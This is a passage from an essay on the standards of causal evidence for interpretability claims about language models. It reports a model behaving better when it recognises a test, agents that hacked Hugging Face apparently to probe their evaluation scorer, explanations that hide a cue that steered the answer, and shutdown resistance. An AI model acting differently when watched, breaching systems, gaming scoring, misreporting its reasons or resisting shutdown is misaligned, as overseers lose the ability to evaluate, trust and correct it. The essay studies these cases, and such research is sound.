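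Claims about what a model believes or wants are harder to classify. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) discusses researchers who call an internal state a belief if it is usually accurate, fits with other such states, appears across many topics and guides the model's output. Some early truth probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones. Later researchers found one direction that tracks truth in general and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated.

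Friedman and Duede argue that even a good probe for truth might not distinguish belief from what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose of acting. A hiker who finds a mushroom may accept that it is poisonous because a mistake would be fatal, while believing that it is probably harmless. A belief should change with new evidence but not with the stakes, so we could tell the two apart by changing what is at stake. If the hiker only wants to photograph the mushroom, they may be willing to pick it up.

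Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to watch models in many different situations, and that perfect access to a model's insides may be neither necessary nor sufficient. This is a good objection to requiring an intervention on activations. But changing the evidence or the stakes is still an intervention on the model's situation.

### Reading the answer off the weights

The second premise is too strong if it means that someone must have run the experiment. The hotel classifier's score is a plain sum, so anyone who knows unit 41's weight can work out what ablating the unit will do. Running the review again with the unit ablated would only check their arithmetic. The calculation answers a what-if question, which is all that Woodward's account of explanation requires.

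Exact calculations soon become too long for a person to follow, so people use shortcuts. A common one is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when we change an activation very slightly. Suppose the next layer computes

ReLU(1 − 0.4*h*)

and the activation *h* is 3. The expression in brackets is −0.2, so the result is zero, and it stays at zero when *h* changes slightly. The gradient is therefore zero too, which might suggest that *h* doesn't matter. But setting *h* to zero would raise the result to 1.

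A derivation can replace an experiment if it covers the whole change that the claim is about. The gradient covers only tiny changes, so it supports only claims about those. In a large network, running the model again is usually the most efficient way to do the full calculation, so the distinction between derivation and experiment matters less than it does in biology.

### Whether usefulness is enough

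Researchers may not need to know what a part of a model does if they can use it to make the model safer. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for a larger goal. Under what the paper calls method minimalism, researchers first try simple methods, such as prompting or reading a model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

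The team learned this partly from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving them on measures such as how accurately they reconstructed activations, but learned little about whether they were useful. The team had also predicted that a probe built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this prediction turned out to be mostly false when they tested it.

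Their main example of success is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction associated with this recognition and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

The subtraction is already an intervention, and the result shows that it changed the rate. But the audit was meant to help Anthropic judge how the model would behave in real use. The 8% is a good guide to that only if the subtraction made the model less aware of the test without causing bad behaviour in some other way. Subtracting other directions of the same size would help show whether it did. So the result's usefulness depends on a causal claim, even though nobody had to work out how the model recognises tests.

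Joshi and colleagues similarly object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations on which the method would solve the proxy task and still fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues set nearly the same requirement in practical terms when they advise researchers to drop any proxy task if success on it wouldn't convince them that they had made progress. Joshi and colleagues think causal theory can identify which methods will fail before anyone deploys them, but they leave testing this in advance to future work. The pragmatists have already found failures through experiments.

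Usefulness is enough for some purposes. If a company wants an alarm that goes off when a conversation turns dangerous, a probe whose output only correlates with danger will do, provided it keeps working on the conversations the company receives. The company has to test that, and it shouldn't claim that the probe detects the cause of the danger.

### Different questions and different standards

Pluralists think there is no single standard, because people ask for explanations for different reasons. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four kinds. For the hotel classifier, they might look like this:

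- An engineer who wants to fix mistakes on negated praise needs a diagnostic explanation of the network's inner workings.
- A guest who asks why the website labelled their review a complaint needs the output made understandable, which Yao calls explication.
- A manager who wants to know when to trust the labels needs stable generalisations about the classifier, or an expectation-explanation.
- A regulator who asks whether a hotel should use the labels to decide on refunds needs a role-explanation, which justifies using the classifier in that setting.

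Yao's pluralism is less of an alternative to the intervention test than it seems, because it relies on Woodward's theory and judges each kind of explanation by the changes it helps people make. The engineer changes the network, while the regulator changes how people use it. Yao also distinguishes an explanation's accuracy from whether it helps someone understand. An explanation that satisfies the guest could therefore be a poor guide for the engineer, and pluralism does not justify presenting one kind of explanation as the other.

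*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies explanations by the level of organisation they describe, their mode of analysis, the period they cover and how widely they generalise. It applies this scheme to work on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to do well on new data much later. The period an explanation covers affects what evidence is needed to test it. To test a claim that a certain training setting caused grokking, researchers have to change the setting and train the network again, because ablating a unit in the finished network doesn't show what caused grokking during training.

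Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it. Someone who wants to steer a model crudely can accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Purpose therefore affects how precise and general an explanation has to be, but it doesn't make a correlation causal.

### A control for the variable itself

When a model explains an answer it has already given, it may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may make up a plausible story from the answer alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for telling these apart and tests it on cases with a known cause.

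The experiment added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, three open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters chose that option about 22% of the time without this cue and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it. The models then explained their answers. In three of the four models tested in all, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the cue, and in the fourth 6.4% did.

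These omissions don't show whether the model ignored the cue while writing the explanation or whether the cue influenced the explanation without appearing in it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models for three common kinds of evidence and paired each with a control designed to catch a particular mistake.

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Another possible reason | Control |
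|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Those components matter for any text | Components of the same kind, layer and general importance |
| Activations moved from the answer to the explanation change it | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue, or with neutral text of the same length |
| A direction in the activations identifies the cue | The information is there but has no effect | A direction found by the same method from shuffled cue labels |

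Only the difference between the two effects counts:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

If editing activations along the cue direction moves the explanation's next-token probabilities by 10 units, and editing along the control direction moves them by 7, only the 3-unit difference can be evidence about the cue.

None of the three kinds of evidence passed its control in the first three models. In one case, a direction identified the cue almost perfectly, and editing along it had the largest effect in the study. The effect was clearly larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry, and many researchers would have considered that comparison sufficient. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. The fitting method probably tends to find directions that affect the output regardless of what they represent.

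A fourth model passed on one measure, but the result is hard to interpret because the real edits and the control edits differed in size. The model also had to explain the same answer whichever option the cue named, so changing the cue changed whether the cue agreed with the answer. The model may have been responding to the disagreement rather than to the option named.

Eftekharizadeh fixed the methods and the rules for judging them before looking at the final test results, and analysed those results only once, which makes it less likely that a direction passes by chance. A failed test leaves the claim unproven, since the model could still use the cue in a way the experiment couldn't detect. The shuffled-label control might also make the test too strict. If the directions it produces overlap with the real one, subtracting the control would remove part of a genuine effect.

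Still, the standard fixes a weakness in requiring only an intervention test. The cue direction had passed such a test and had even outperformed a random direction. The comparison recommended in the dead-salmon argument, between a trained network and a random one, might not have revealed the problem either, because a trained network can contain directions that affect its output without representing the variable in question.

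### The motives of a group of agents

Investigators sometimes need to explain behaviour outside a planned experiment. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR said the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how their evaluation's scoring program worked. OpenAI had earlier said the agents were trying to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

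The agents' messages to each other are evidence about their motive but are not decisive, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. The agents' actions are also evidence. If they wanted the solutions, they should have lost interest once they had them, whereas if they wanted to understand the scoring, they should have kept studying it.

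The strongest evidence about motive would come from changing the situation, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with shutdown resistance. In a secure copy of the task, researchers could explain the scoring fully to some agents and give the solutions to others, then see which change stopped the behaviour. METR's investigators returned to OpenAI twice for more data and experiments, according to a passage quoted from *Brief independent investigation*. Those experiments support the claim about motive more strongly if they changed what the agents stood to gain.

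METR also wants companies to find out how training and deployment produce such motives. Rerunning the finished agents can't show what training contributed, so researchers would have to train models, probably smaller ones, under different conditions.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

People may also mistake an explanation of a model for an explanation of the world. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) distinguishes between claims about a single fitted model, claims about a wider population, and claims about real causes. If the hotel classifier gives "late check-in" a strongly negative value, the hotel doesn't know whether late check-ins make guests complain. It would have to change its check-in times to find out.

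For claims about what a model's parts do, I think the requirement is right if exact calculations count alongside experiments. Other claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A layer contains information about refusal | Accurate predictions on new inputs, and worse results with random labels |
| An activation affects refusal | An intervention or an exact calculation, compared with other changes of the same size |
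| An activation affected this particular answer | A rerun of the same prompt with the same random draws, saying what else stays fixed |
| An activation represents harmfulness | Interventions whose effects are specific to harmfulness, and which also work on new kinds of request |
| This circuit is the only mechanism for a task | Tests for backup components and for rival explanations that fit equally well |
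| A model's explanation draws on the real cause of its answer | An effect larger than that of a control without the cue's identity |
| An agent acted from a certain motive | Changes to its incentives, instructions or information that separate rival motives |
| Training produced a behaviour | Retraining with the suspected cause changed |
| No model could do better | A proof, and a check that its assumptions hold |
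| A method is useful for a task | Success under realistic conditions, compared with simpler methods |
| A factor matters in the world outside the model | Evidence about causes in the world, such as an experiment there |
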